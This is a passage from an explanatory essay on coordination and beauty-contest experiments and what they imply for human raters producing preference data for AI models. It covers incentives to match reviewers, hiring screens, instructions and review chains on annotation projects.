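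When players earned points only for agreeing, they would have done best to ignore their private numbers, which their partners could not see. One group of eight nearly did so and earned 99.9 of a possible 100 points a round, but most did not. In the first 12 sessions, players still gave their private number a weight of 0.226 in the last five rounds, and they earned an average of 77 points a round. Groups in other sessions who saw only the shared number averaged 92. When those groups later saw both numbers, they averaged 88, a difference that could be chance. People find it hard to disregard what they alone know, even when they would earn more by doing so. Ratings should therefore still reflect raters' own judgment a little, even under strong pressure to agree.

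### Mistaken beliefs about the partner

Players may have relied too little on the shared number because they misjudged what their partners were thinking. Cornand and Heinemann also asked people to estimate the true value and then their partner's estimate of it. The correct weight on the private reading is 0.5 for the first estimate and 0.25 for the second. In sessions where this task came early, players used 0.512 and 0.428. They understood that the shared number was as good a guide to the true value as their private reading, but underestimated how much better it was for predicting their partner's estimate.

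Cornand and Heinemann then calculated what each group would have done if it had made this mistake but otherwise reasoned without limit. For the later sessions at r = 0.5, the calculated weights average 0.41, compared with an observed average of 0.464 and an equilibrium of 0.333, so the mistake explains a little over half of the gap. In the earlier sessions at r = 0.5, it explains almost none of the gap. The 2010 working paper concludes that players also took a limited number of steps of reasoning. The abstract of the published version, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013), mentions only the mistaken belief.

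If the mistaken belief is a large part of the explanation, showing raters how their colleagues score could make ratings worse. Raters would learn how closely their colleagues follow the shared cue, and those who want to agree with them would have reason to follow it more closely too.

### Practice at matching

The order of the games also affected the results. In the first 12 sessions, people played ten rounds of the pure matching game before the game that rewarded both accuracy and agreement. In the last six sessions, they played the matching game at the end. At r = 0.5, people who had already played the matching game initially put a weight of 0.415 on their private reading, compared with 0.479 for the others. By the second half of the game, the difference had shrunk to 0.440 against 0.464 and was no longer significant.

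The same habit may have affected answers that earned nothing for matching. Players in the first 12 sessions, who estimated the true value at the end, gave their private reading a weight of 0.470, compared with 0.512 for players who made the estimate before any matching game. The evidence for this effect is borderline, and the two sets of sessions were about a year apart and differed in pay and in some of the other games.

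Cornand and Heinemann think that players learned during the matching game how useful the shared number was for predicting others. Raters could learn the same lesson on a rating project. A rater who spends the first week learning to match a supervisor's scores might keep doing so in later tasks meant to collect the rater's own opinion. These experiments suggest that the effect would be small and would fade, but only if later work gives raters a reason to drop the habit.

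### Individual players are hard to classify

A group's average can fit a level of reasoning that hardly anyone in the group follows. Shapiro and colleagues studied individual choices by 60 people in groups of four, using six different matching weights from 0.15 to 0.95. In some sessions the whole group saw the same two numbers, and in others one of the numbers was private. A player was counted as following a level if, over five rounds, their choices were closer to its prediction than to any other level's and missed it on average by less than a tenth of the distance between the two numbers.

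At r = 0.95, players followed a level in 91% of these five-round runs when all the information was shared, but in only 19% when one number was private. The goal in both versions was to be close to the true value and, above all, to half of the others' average. At r = 0.15, the figure was under 8% in both versions. With private information, players who started on some level often dropped to a lower one or stopped following any. These comparisons involve only 17 and 13 people, and the experimenters did not tell players exactly how noisy the numbers were, which probably made the private version harder.

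Raters always have some private information because they read the answers themselves, so level-k reasoning is a doubtful way to work out what an individual rater is doing. It predicts a group's average better, since here too players relied on the shared number less than they would in equilibrium.

### Good cues and poor cues

In Cornand and Heinemann's games, the shared cue and the private reading were equally reliable, but an answer's length or confident tone is usually much poorer evidence than a careful reading. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, varied the shared cue's reliability. They put 108 people in Lyon into groups of six. The private number was always within 10 of the true value, while the shared number was within 5, 10 or 20. In each round, players first gave their best estimate of the true value, then made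 a second choice that also paid for matching the other players.

The table shows the weight on the shared cue, with the correct or equilibrium weight in brackets.

| Largest possible error in the cue | Best estimate | Choice at r = 0.5 | Choice at r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.61 (0.41) |

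Players adjusted far too little to the cue's quality, underusing good cues and overusing poor ones. Even when only accuracy counted, they gave a poor cue a weight of 0.36, more than three times what its quality justified. In the groups that played at r = 0.5, adding the reward for matching raised the poor cue's weight by only about 0.11.

This result is less reassuring than those of the earlier experiments. Equilibrium is an upper limit on the distortion only if people start from honest estimates that are correct. Here they started from estimates that already relied too much on the poor cue, and they ended up well past equilibrium. If raters overuse poor cues such as length in the same way, removing the reward for agreement would solve only part of the problem.

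The middle row is also hard to reconcile with Cornand and Heinemann's results. Both experiments used r = 0.5 and two equally reliable numbers, yet Baeriswyl and Cornand's players put a weight of 0.66 on the cue, almost exactly the equilibrium weight, while Cornand and Heinemann's put between 0.52 and 0.59 on it. The later experiment used groups of six, restricted choices to the range between the two numbers, and asked for a best estimate just beforehand. Any of these could have affected the weight players put on the cue. Across the two experiments, the distortion at r = 0.5 ranged from an eighth of the equilibrium prediction to nearly all of it.

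Rewarding agreement can also change what people look at. In Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*, players divided a fixed amount of attention between two sources. When they were rewarded for matching each other, they gave more attention to the source that everyone would see in nearly the same way, and gave it more weight in their choices. Both effects were weaker than in equilibrium, and most players reasoned at level 2 or below. Players gave up nothing by using their attention, so the experiment tested where people look, but a tired rater can also decide not to look at all.

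### Letting players choose what to aim for

In the experiments so far, the organizers set the matching weight. Boun My and colleagues let 252 players choose their own, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, before they saw any information about the true value. In theory, everyone who will see a shared number should choose 1, because they can match each other perfectly by all repeating that number, while the true value remains uncertain.

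People were less keen on agreement than that. When the private and shared numbers were equally precise, the average choice was 0.63 in one version and 0.53 in another with less noise. When the private number was eight times as precise as the shared one, the average fell to 0.31, meaning that people mostly preferred to be paid for being right. They still gave the shared number a weight of 0.43, although the best estimate of the truth would give it 0.11.

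Groups playing under the same rules also behaved very differently. When the shared number was the much more precise one, one group chose an average matching weight of 0.01 and another chose 0.99. Players learned the others' choices after each round, so groups could develop their own customs. Each version had only six groups, so the averages are uncertain, and several differences between versions only approach statistical significance.

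Across all versions, an increase from 0 to 1 in a player's chosen matching weight was associated with only a modest rise, about 0.10, in the weight they then put on the shared number. Paying raters purely for accuracy, or letting them ask for such pay, might therefore change their ratings less than the theory predicts.

### Language models as players

AI models now do some rating in people's place, so how they play these games matters. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18 in beauty contests and people guessed around 37. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 18 is between two and three steps from 50, and a guess of 37 is less than one step from it.

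Deeper reasoning doesn't make a model better at predicting people. If human guesses average 37, the winning number is about 25, and a model that guesses 18 has assumed that people second-guess each other more than they do. A model predicting what human raters will choose could make the same kind of mistake.

Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the two-thirds game, the models played a repeated game in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Teo concludes that each model plays at a fixed level that depends on its size. Human contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' stayed flat or rose. Teo takes this as a sign that the models were not revising their beliefs about the other players.

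Human groups contain a mixture of shallow and deep reasoners. Teo could make a model's choices more varied, for instance by raising the temperature (which makes its output more random), but this did not reproduce the human mixture. If the same is true of rating, a panel made up of copies of one model would be less varied than it looks. The copies would probably share many errors, which averaging their scores would not remove.

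The guessing game is well known, so a model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning* (2025) tries to limit this by disguising the game, and compares models with 132 students and 130 professionals who knew game theory. Many games also cannot distinguish between the deeper levels of reasoning. To address this, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) introduces games in which every choice corresponds to exactly one level. It then compares the depth of a model's written reasoning with the level its choice corresponds to.

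*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggests that people may also play differently against a machine. A human rater whose work an AI model checks might therefore make different guesses about the checker than about a colleague. Teo's games have no private reading and no shared cue, so they can't show how far a model would rely on an answer's length or tone when rating it.

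### What players knew and raters have to guess

The organizers of the human experiments told players how their pay would depend on accuracy and agreement. Cornand and Heinemann also explained how the computer produced the numbers, and they started only after everyone had correctly answered questions about the rules. A rater rarely knows how many of their ratings someone will check, what the checker will compare them with, or how many disagreements would get them fired, so they have to guess both the stakes and how much matching counts.

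A rater who has never heard of an agreement check has little reason to try to match anyone, but one who has just seen a colleague dismissed for disagreeing may behave as if r were close to 1. So the weights measured in the laboratory can't simply be applied to an annotation team, even one that uses the same scoring rule. The games also rewarded agreement by design, so they show how people respond to such a reward, not how often raters face one.

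Raters also get different feedback than the players did. In the games with a true value, players learned that value after every round and could see when following the shared number had misled them. Many raters never find out which answer was better, though they may hear that they disagreed with the majority. If they adjust as Nagel's players did, towards whatever would have done better last time, they will learn from that feedback only to agree with the majority.

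## Experiments that ask for a judgment or for a prediction

In the games above, people tried to predict each other's answers because agreement earned them points. Asking people what others will choose can have the same effect. To measure the difference this makes, an experimenter can show two groups the same items, ask one group for its own judgment and the other for a prediction, and compare the answers.

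### Cute animals and pretty faces

NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* describes such a test, which the American public radio network ran in 2011 with about 12,000 people. Everyone watched three videos, one each of a kitten, a slow loris (a small primate with large eyes) and a baby polar bear. NPR randomly assigned people to two groups. It asked the first group which animal they thought was cutest, and the second which animal other participants were most likely to vote cutest. The kitten got 50% of the votes in the first group and 76% in the second. One listener in the second group liked the loris best but voted for the kitten because she expected everybody else to.

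Each group had about 6,000 people, so chance can't explain a gap that large. But the participants came from the audience of an economics podcast and chose to take part, and NPR didn't pay anyone for predicting correctly. The gap might be different for other people, or if correct predictions earned money.

The 76% who named the kitten need not have overestimated its popularity. Each person could name only one animal, so anyone who thought the kitten was even slightly ahead should have named it. If everyone had predicted perfectly, the kitten would have got 100%. Asking which item will win turns a modest lead into near-unanimity, even among people who know the lead is modest. In Bradley-Terry terms, 50% puts the kitten level with the other two animals combined, while 76% puts it about 1.1 points ahead. Raters who predict the crowd's choice could therefore make popular items look more popular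 than they are, even if every prediction is correct.

People also misjudge what a crowd prefers, especially when no item stands out. Lanteri and Novarese (2008), in *The beauty of the contest*, showed Italian law students 36 portraits of contestants from the 2003 Miss World pageant. The students voted for their three favorites, then for the three portraits they thought had received the most votes. Correct answers entered them in a raffle for €15. On average, students changed 1.75 of their three choices, so they didn't assume that the group shared their taste.

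The students' predictions were poor. The three winning portraits received 53 of the 174 votes in the first round but only 44 of 174 in the second. The students would have named more winners by repeating their own favorites, partly because those votes had decided the winners. Miss Brazil and Miss Hungary had tied for fourth place with 15 votes each, yet 37 people predicted success for Miss Brazil and only 8 for Miss Hungary. Miss Belarus, with 3 votes in the first round, got 12 in the second, as many as the portrait that had come first.

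The students were much better at identifying the unpopular portraits. Of the 18 portraits that got at most one vote in the second round, 15 had also been among the least popular in the first. Lanteri and Novarese looked for features that might explain which portraits students overestimated, such as hair color or position on the page, and found none.

Two answers from a good chatbot will usually both be fluent and plausible, so comparing them is probably more like comparing two of the popular portraits than a popular one and an unpopular one. Raters who tried to guess which answer the crowd would choose could settle on the wrong one, as the students did with Miss Brazil. The data would then show a strong preference that few of the raters had.

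### Paying people to match each other

Sometimes researchers want to know what a group regards as acceptable, regardless of what each member privately thinks. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* introduced a way to measure this by deliberately turning rating into a beauty contest, in which participants try to predict each other's ratings. Participants read about a situation such as the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to someone else. They rate every possible gift on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then pick one gift at random and pay a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating.

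Krupka and Weber's method is the two-rater model with r = 1, so people could coordinate on any rating. The method works only if the shared norm is the most obvious thing to coordinate on. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, explain that Krupka and Weber left a neutral option off the scale because people might have coordinated on the middle of the scale instead of the norm.

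The original Krupka-Weber instructions ask participants whether they believe an action is appropriate, but the bonus depends on matching the most common response. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, points out that the question and the bonus can conflict. A company creates the same conflict if it asks raters which answer is better but rewards them for agreeing with other raters. Tests of the method are therefore useful evidence about annotation, even though they concern sharing money rather than chatbots.

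### Shared norms or merely obvious answers

Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested whether people would coordinate on something irrelevant. They put a face next to each rating, from a red frowning face for "very socially inappropriate" to a green smiling one for "very socially appropriate". In one version, the green face was larger than the others. In a pilot without the ratings, 50 people had to choose the same face as most other participants, and 88% chose the enlarged green one.

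In the main experiment, 773 people rated the dictator game with or without the faces. The faces made no detectable difference to ratings of gifts of half the money or less, on which people largely agree. People disagree about larger gifts, and the faces did change those ratings. The share of participants who rated giving away all $10 as "very socially appropriate" was 37% without faces, 53% with equal-sized faces, and 52% with the enlarged green face. Enlarging the face did not raise this share further, perhaps because a happy face was already an obvious choice. In another pilot with faces of equal size, 78% had chosen the green one.

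This fits the theory that people lean on a shared cue when their other evidence is weak. But the effect may not be reliable. In the published version, *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021), Fallucchi and Nosenzo report on more than 3,000 people and conclude that the method is robust, especially when the norm is clear. According to Charness and colleagues, a second study did not reproduce the distortion. They also cite experiments in which more natural rivals to the norm, such as a well-known law, did not distort ratings.

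Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, compared ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. All three groups reported much the same norms, so the ratings don't seem to reflect the raters' own interests.

When experimenters pay people to match each other's answers, the participants seem to report a shared belief if they have one, rather than rely on the most obvious cue. That is less reassuring for a rating project than for a study of norms, because a shared belief can be wrong. If most raters believe that the sky reflects the ocean, paying them to match will elicit that mistaken belief. Length and a confident tone are also more tempting cues than a smiley face, because raters have some reason to associate them with quality.

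### How far predictions differ from opinions

König-Kersting compared opinions and predictions directly, with 1,228 American participants recruited online. Without a bonus, some gave their own ratings of the dictator game and others predicted most people's ratings. The rest did versions of the Krupka-Weber task. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three, and reminding people of the bonus on every screen didn't matter either.

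One possible reason is that many people didn't notice which question they were answering. In the first of two experiments, only 52% could say afterwards whether they were supposed to give their own view or other people's. In the second, participants had to answer this correctly before they started, and 69% still got it right at the end. The ratings hardly changed, and restricting the analysis to people who understood the task didn't change the comparison between opinions and predictions.

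König-Kersting attributes this to opinions and norms about the dictator game mostly coinciding. If nearly everyone thinks it is mean to keep all $10, and knows that others think so too, they will answer both questions the same way. König-Kersting warns against expecting the same result where personal views and norms diverge, and cites earlier research that found such cases.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, did find a difference by looking at a subtler judgment. They asked each of 751 Americans about one of two versions of the dictator game. In the first, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the second, both people start with $5, and the dictator can also take money from the other person. Either game can end with $6 for the dictator and $4 for the other person, but the dictator reaches that split by giving $4 in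 the first and taking $1 in the second.

People rated taking as less appropriate than giving, even when the final amounts were the same. The table shows how far apart the average ratings were, on a scale from −1 to 1, for outcomes that left the dictator with more money than the other person.

| What participants reported | Bonus for matching | Gap between giving and taking |
|---|---|---|
| Their own rating | No | 0.43 |
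| A prediction of the most common own rating | Yes | 0.36 |
| A prediction of the most common own rating | No | 0.27 |
| A rating meant to match others doing the same task (Krupka-Weber) | Yes | 0.22 |
| A rating meant to match others doing the same task (Krupka-Weber) | No | 0.17 |

The gap was about twice as large in people's own ratings as in the paid Krupka-Weber task, a statistically significant difference. The bonuses had no significant effect. Nearly half of the people in the Krupka-Weber groups misunderstood the task at first, compared with under 10% of those giving their own ratings, but Huffman and colleagues think confusion is the smaller part of the explanation. They suspect that people who are unsure what others will say fall back on the final amounts of money, which are the same in both versions. If so, trying to match others made people less sensitive to a detail they cared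 about when giving their own ratings. Raters trying to match each other might likewise overlook a factual error that they would have marked down on their own.

Huffman and colleagues also checked which ratings best predicted how 106 students in Krupka and Weber's original study had divided the money. Participants' own ratings did best, but only slightly. These were not purely personal opinions, since participants rated what is *socially* appropriate, which the instructions defined as what most people would agree is right. On sensitive topics, people giving their own ratings may also choose the answer that makes them look good.

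Asking people what they think and asking them to predict what others think can produce opposite answers when people are wrong about each other's views, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. This would happen if most raters knew why the sky is blue but assumed their colleagues thought it reflected the ocean. Charness and colleagues note that in such cases, people's predictions won't accurately reveal what others think.

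### Asking for both

Charness and colleagues describe a method by Bicchieri and Xiao that collects both judgments and predictions. Participants first say whether someone should take a particular action. They then guess how many others said yes, and earn money if the guess is right. The experimenter can detect pluralistic ignorance by comparing what people think with what they believe others think.

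Text annotation could use the same two steps. A rater would say whether a comment is offensive, then estimate the share of other raters who would call it offensive. The second question should ask for a share because predictions of the majority view would hide minority views, as in Coyne's song-lyric example.

Whether raters' own labels or their guesses about the crowd give a better estimate of the crowd's view depends on how many people label each comment. If the true share is 30%, the share among five randomly chosen raters' own labels will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Five informed guesses about the crowd could easily be closer. With a thousand raters, the typical error from using their own labels falls to about 1.4 points, and guesses are unlikely to beat it. Adding raters also doesn't make the guesses more accurate if everyone misjudges the crowd in the same direction.

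The order of the questions could matter too. People tend to assume that others agree with them (the false-consensus effect). Charness and colleagues list this as a threat to methods that ask for an opinion first. A project with the budget could avoid the problem by asking each question to a separate group, as Huffman and colleagues did.

### When a prediction is the better question

Elections are the best-known case where asking for predictions can help. A pollster can ask people how they will vote or who they think will win. The second question can produce the better forecast because voters know something about how their friends, relatives and colleagues will vote.

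Suppose 55% of voters support candidate A, and each person in a poll knows how ten other people will vote. If those ten are a random sample, about 63% of respondents will see a majority for A among the ten votes and their own, and so predict that A will win. In a poll of 101 people, most respondents would support A about 84% of the time, but most would predict that A will win more than 99% of the time. The real advantage of asking for predictions must be smaller, since friends tend to vote alike and several respondents may know the same people. In a group whose members mostly talk to each other, nearly everyone could be wrong about how the country will vote.

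The extra information is useful because popularity decides an election, but a voter who expects A to win has not said whether A would govern well. A company that wants to know which of two greetings its users will like could also sensibly ask raters to predict this.

### Wording and beliefs in preference data

Two studies of preference data tested smaller changes. Both kept the items the same and changed what people had in mind when they chose, but neither asked people to predict anyone's approval.

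In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. A person can judge such a path by the points collected so far or by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. These rules sometimes favor different paths. For example, a path that detours to collect two coins has more points than one of the same length that heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet, though the second path's moves are better.

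Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs of paths, each with a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Compared with the first question, the question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards the points rule by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved choices towards the other rule, but by so little that it could be chance. Even the significant result is weaker than it looks, because the test compared individual choices, which are not independent when the same nine people make them.

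A follow-up experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither of two alternative questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead moved people significantly towards the decision-making rule. Rewording a question can therefore change people's reports unexpectedly, so a project would need to test a new question before relying on it.

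Training had clearer effects than wording. People who learned to calculate one of the rules and practiced it with feedback followed it much more closely afterward. When people trained on the vehicle game later judged paths in a different game, those who had learned the points rule still applied it more than untrained people did. Those who had learned the decision-making rule did not, possibly because it was tiring to calculate. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, an instruction to judge honestly may have little effect on raters who have spent weeks practicing how to match a supervisor.

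Choices can also change when the question stays the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, participants compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before comparing the clips, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

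People who had watched the crashes chose cautious driving more often than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and counted only the choices they said they were extremely confident about, so the result might not hold for less attentive or less certain raters.

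Everyone saw the same clips, so the differences came from what people believed about the car. A belief about the audience for a rating might have a similar effect, although the driving study didn't test this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites earlier experiments that came closer to testing it. In those experiments, people often changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from their answers. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow.

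## Whom raters try to satisfy at work

Experimenters can choose both the question people answer and what people are paid for. But a rater on a commercial project gets a hiring test, instructions, feedback from a reviewer and a wage, sometimes from different organizations. Each can give the rater a reason to predict a different person's judgment. Documents about such projects describe the rules, so they are better evidence of what raters had reason to do than of what they did.

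### Getting hired

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to rate answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. The 75% cutoff mentioned earlier applied separately to the flags and to the rankings. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, and the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice.

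That cutoff was hard to meet. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If the screening items were equally hard, a typical researcher would have scored just below the cutoff.

Raters screened by comparing their judgments with the researchers' agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while unscreened raters from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened raters may have relied more on obvious features of the answers, or the screened raters may have noticed subtler problems and differed over how much they mattered. Agreement can rise as accuracy falls, so these figures don't show which group rated better.

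*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar test to hire annotators for training a reward model for AI-generated pictures. Candidates from an annotation company studied the researchers' documents and examples. The researchers then measured each candidate's agreement with their own choices and with the annotators' majority choice, and didn't hire those who scored low. A candidate who understood the test had reason to predict what the researchers and the majority would choose.

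The test items for the finished reward model also came from annotators who agreed with Xu and colleagues more often than others did. The model predicted 65% of these annotators' choices correctly, a figure that measures how well it predicts raters whose judgments resemble the researchers'.

A hiring test can select people who already judge as the researchers do, without making anyone predict approval. But the test can't distinguish these people from candidates who are good at guessing what the researchers would say, and it can favor the guessers. Suppose the researchers' answer key is right on 85% of the items. A candidate who is always right scores 85%, while one who has learned to reproduce the researchers' verdicts, mistakes included, can score higher.

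According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic mainly hired experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in 2022 and kept the most prolific. It did not filter them by agreement. Coyne adds that Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work but mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' judgments with the researchers' own.

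*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Some newer projects use different criteria. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used a pilot to select three annotators for the quality of their work and the consistency of their own ratings. Screening for self-consistency gives raters no reason to predict what anyone else thinks, although screening for quality might, depending on who decides what counts as good.

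### Following the instructions

Instructions often direct raters' attention to the user. InstructGPT's raters had to infer what the writer of each request wanted. For borderline cases, their guiding question was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help them with the task. Judging an answer's quality includes working out what the user needs. Raters can easily confuse this with predicting the user's approval when the user would probably like a wrong answer.

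The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that raters could misread what a user had intended. They also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Raters instead marked more specific problems, such as violent content.

The researchers also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore follow the instructions both times and still reverse a verdict. An outsider who saw only the two verdicts might mistake this for inconsistency.

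Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that recruits experts for AI developers, has a similar tension. It tells raters that their choices will align the model with "the expectations of users", but asks them to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. A user who believes that the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean expects an answer that says so, but the accurate answer is that air scatters blue light more than red. Raters must also explain each ranking in terms of the three criteria, which gives them some reason to judge the answers on their merits.

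In one version of Mercor's task, raters write the requests themselves, and a helpful answer is one that follows their instructions, so they don't have to imagine what another user would want. But they may reward an answer for agreeing with them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether someone other than the author of a request should rate the answers to avoid this sycophancy. A separate rater avoids that problem but has to guess what the author wanted.

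ImageReward's instructions include a question about how happy the rater would be to receive the picture. In unclear cases, ImageReward instructs raters to infer the intent of the user who submitted the text.

In a voluntary survey, all 19 InstructGPT raters who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. They didn't report the uncertainty Coyne suspects about whose standards to apply. But only about half the team replied, and two raters can both feel sure of their task while understanding it differently.

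### Passing review

A rater's most immediate audience is usually whoever checks the ratings, rather than the user. On ImageReward, one person rated the pictures for each request, an inspector checked the work, and the project sent invalid ratings to someone else to redo. Raters who wanted to avoid having their work redone had reason to predict the inspector's verdict. The software also blocked any ranking that contradicted the scores the rater had just given, which accounts for some of the consistency in the data.

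The people who check raters' work also have to satisfy someone. *SAM 3* (2025), on a Meta model that outlines objects in images, gives an unusually clear description of this chain from researchers to vendor to annotators. The researchers checked the work of an outside vendor's annotators and of its quality team. They met the vendor weekly, answered questions about odd cases in a shared spreadsheet, and kept updating the guidelines. This helped to "align the vendor to our desired output", and the vendor in turn checked individual annotators and gave them feedback. The approved answer seldom differs from the correct one when annotators outline a dog, but the same chain could cause more trouble when they have to choose between two plausible essays.

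Preference data often passes through a similar chain. Lambert describes contracts in which a developer and a vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers ratings in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of those batches. A vendor that wants another contract has a strong incentive to learn what the developer keeps. If this works well, raters learn to apply the instructions correctly. They may also learn the developer's tastes, which the developer would have trouble noticing because ratings that match its tastes look right to it.

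Some projects check workers more closely when reviewers overturn more of their labels. *InterviewSim* (2026) had workers label interview videos as suitable or unsuitable, and defined each worker's accuracy as the share of labels that reviewers confirmed. It checked a small sample from the two workers who scored about 96% or more, a larger sample from three who scored about 94%, and everything from three who scored below 87%. The task mostly concerned plain facts about the videos, so the reviewers were probably right in most cases. If a project used the same rule for preference ratings, the raters who disagreed most with reviewers would have the most reason to start predicting the reviewers' judgments.

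Reviewers can instead check how raters explain their choices. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters recruited through the research platform Prolific compared two actions by an AI agent, marked any leaks of private information, chose the better action and explained why. An AI model scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers then reviewed raters with many weak explanations and removed all of a rater's labels if they confirmed the problem. Raters can write a specific explanation for either choice, so this check gives them less reason to predict the reviewer's verdict. But a rater who picks the answer they expect to be popular can still find specific reasons for it afterwards.

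An AI reviewer could also shift raters' answers toward its own. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people rated facts about a user as relevant to a request about 20% of the time, while AI judges did so 40–60% of the time. Raters whose jobs depended on agreeing with those AI judges would have to mark facts as relevant much more often than they thought right.

### Getting paid and keeping the job

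The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* earned about $18 an hour. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts recruited through the data company Snorkel AI typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, while others took part unpaid through their law firms' pro bono programs. They could skip any task that made them uncomfortable, such as one outside their area of practice, so they were under less pressure to guess. SAM 3's annotators earned an hourly wage set by the vendor.

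Hourly pay doesn't directly reward agreement, but a rater who disagrees too often may lose the work. On some crowdwork sites, a client can reject a finished task and refuse to pay for it. Other clients then see a lower approval rate and may exclude the worker from their projects, so a rejection can cost the worker far more than the pay for one task. A worker who needs a 99% approval rate, for example, can have at most one rejection in every hundred tasks. If clients reject work for disagreeing with a majority or an answer key, the matching weight r could be high even though nobody pays a bonus for agreement.

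Raters may also find it hard to give their own view even when asked. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to think about their own social position while judging content. Some engaged deeply and revised their judgments, but others withdrew, for reasons that included discomfort, doubt about whether their identity should matter, and the pressure of crowd work that rewards speed. Asking raters for their own view doesn't necessarily change habits they have learned on other jobs.

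### Guessing what the client wants

Interviews give more direct evidence of whom annotators have in mind. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on 24 interviews about image labeling, mostly at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. When asked, informants at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

An Argentine team had to count and classify vehicles at a gas station for a client that was testing several annotation companies before awarding a contract. The client let the companies choose their own categories. The team's quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". The team could instead have asked which categories best described the vehicles. Annotators took questions to a reviewer, who could ask the team leader, then the quality department, and finally the client.

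A reviewer on the same team recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. She was right to accept the correction if the client was defining its own categories. But someone who has learned to treat the client's view as correct by definition may also accept a correction when the client has made a factual mistake.

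Most annotators in these interviews didn't feel forced to give up their own judgment. They usually found the labels self-evident, and their views mostly matched the client's. The gas station project was an exception because its instructions were so open. This pattern fits the earlier experiments on social norms, in which people's opinions and predictions differed little when the answer was obvious. The better of two good chatbot answers is often less obvious than whether a vehicle is a truck.

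*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), based partly on interviews with 25 annotators in India, describes how newcomers learn the work. Companies usually trained them for about two weeks, then again before each project. Under time pressure, some companies skipped the project training, and newcomers learned by sitting next to experienced colleagues. They could pick up useful skills this way, but also unwritten habits. As in the two-rater model, such a habit could last a long time if everyone expected everyone else to follow it.

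These interviews mostly concern image labeling and took place before today's chatbots were widely used. They show that annotators can treat guessing the client's wishes as an ordinary part of the job, but not how often people who compare chatbot answers choose one they privately consider worse.

### Skating judges and Community Notes

Figure skating's governing body reviewed judges whose marks fell far from the rest of the panel. The economist Jungmin Lee studied marks from world championships in a 2008 paper on what he called outlier aversion, and found that judges avoided marks that would make them stand out. These were experienced judges watching the same performance, so expertise alone doesn't remove the incentive to conform.

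Reducing scrutiny can make another bias worse. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating stopped telling the public which judge had given which mark. The economist Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2014 that skaters then benefited slightly more from having a judge of their own nationality on the panel. Officials still reviewed the judging, so the reform didn't test what happens when nobody checks agreement. But the result suggests that hiding raters' identities to protect dissent may also protect favoritism.

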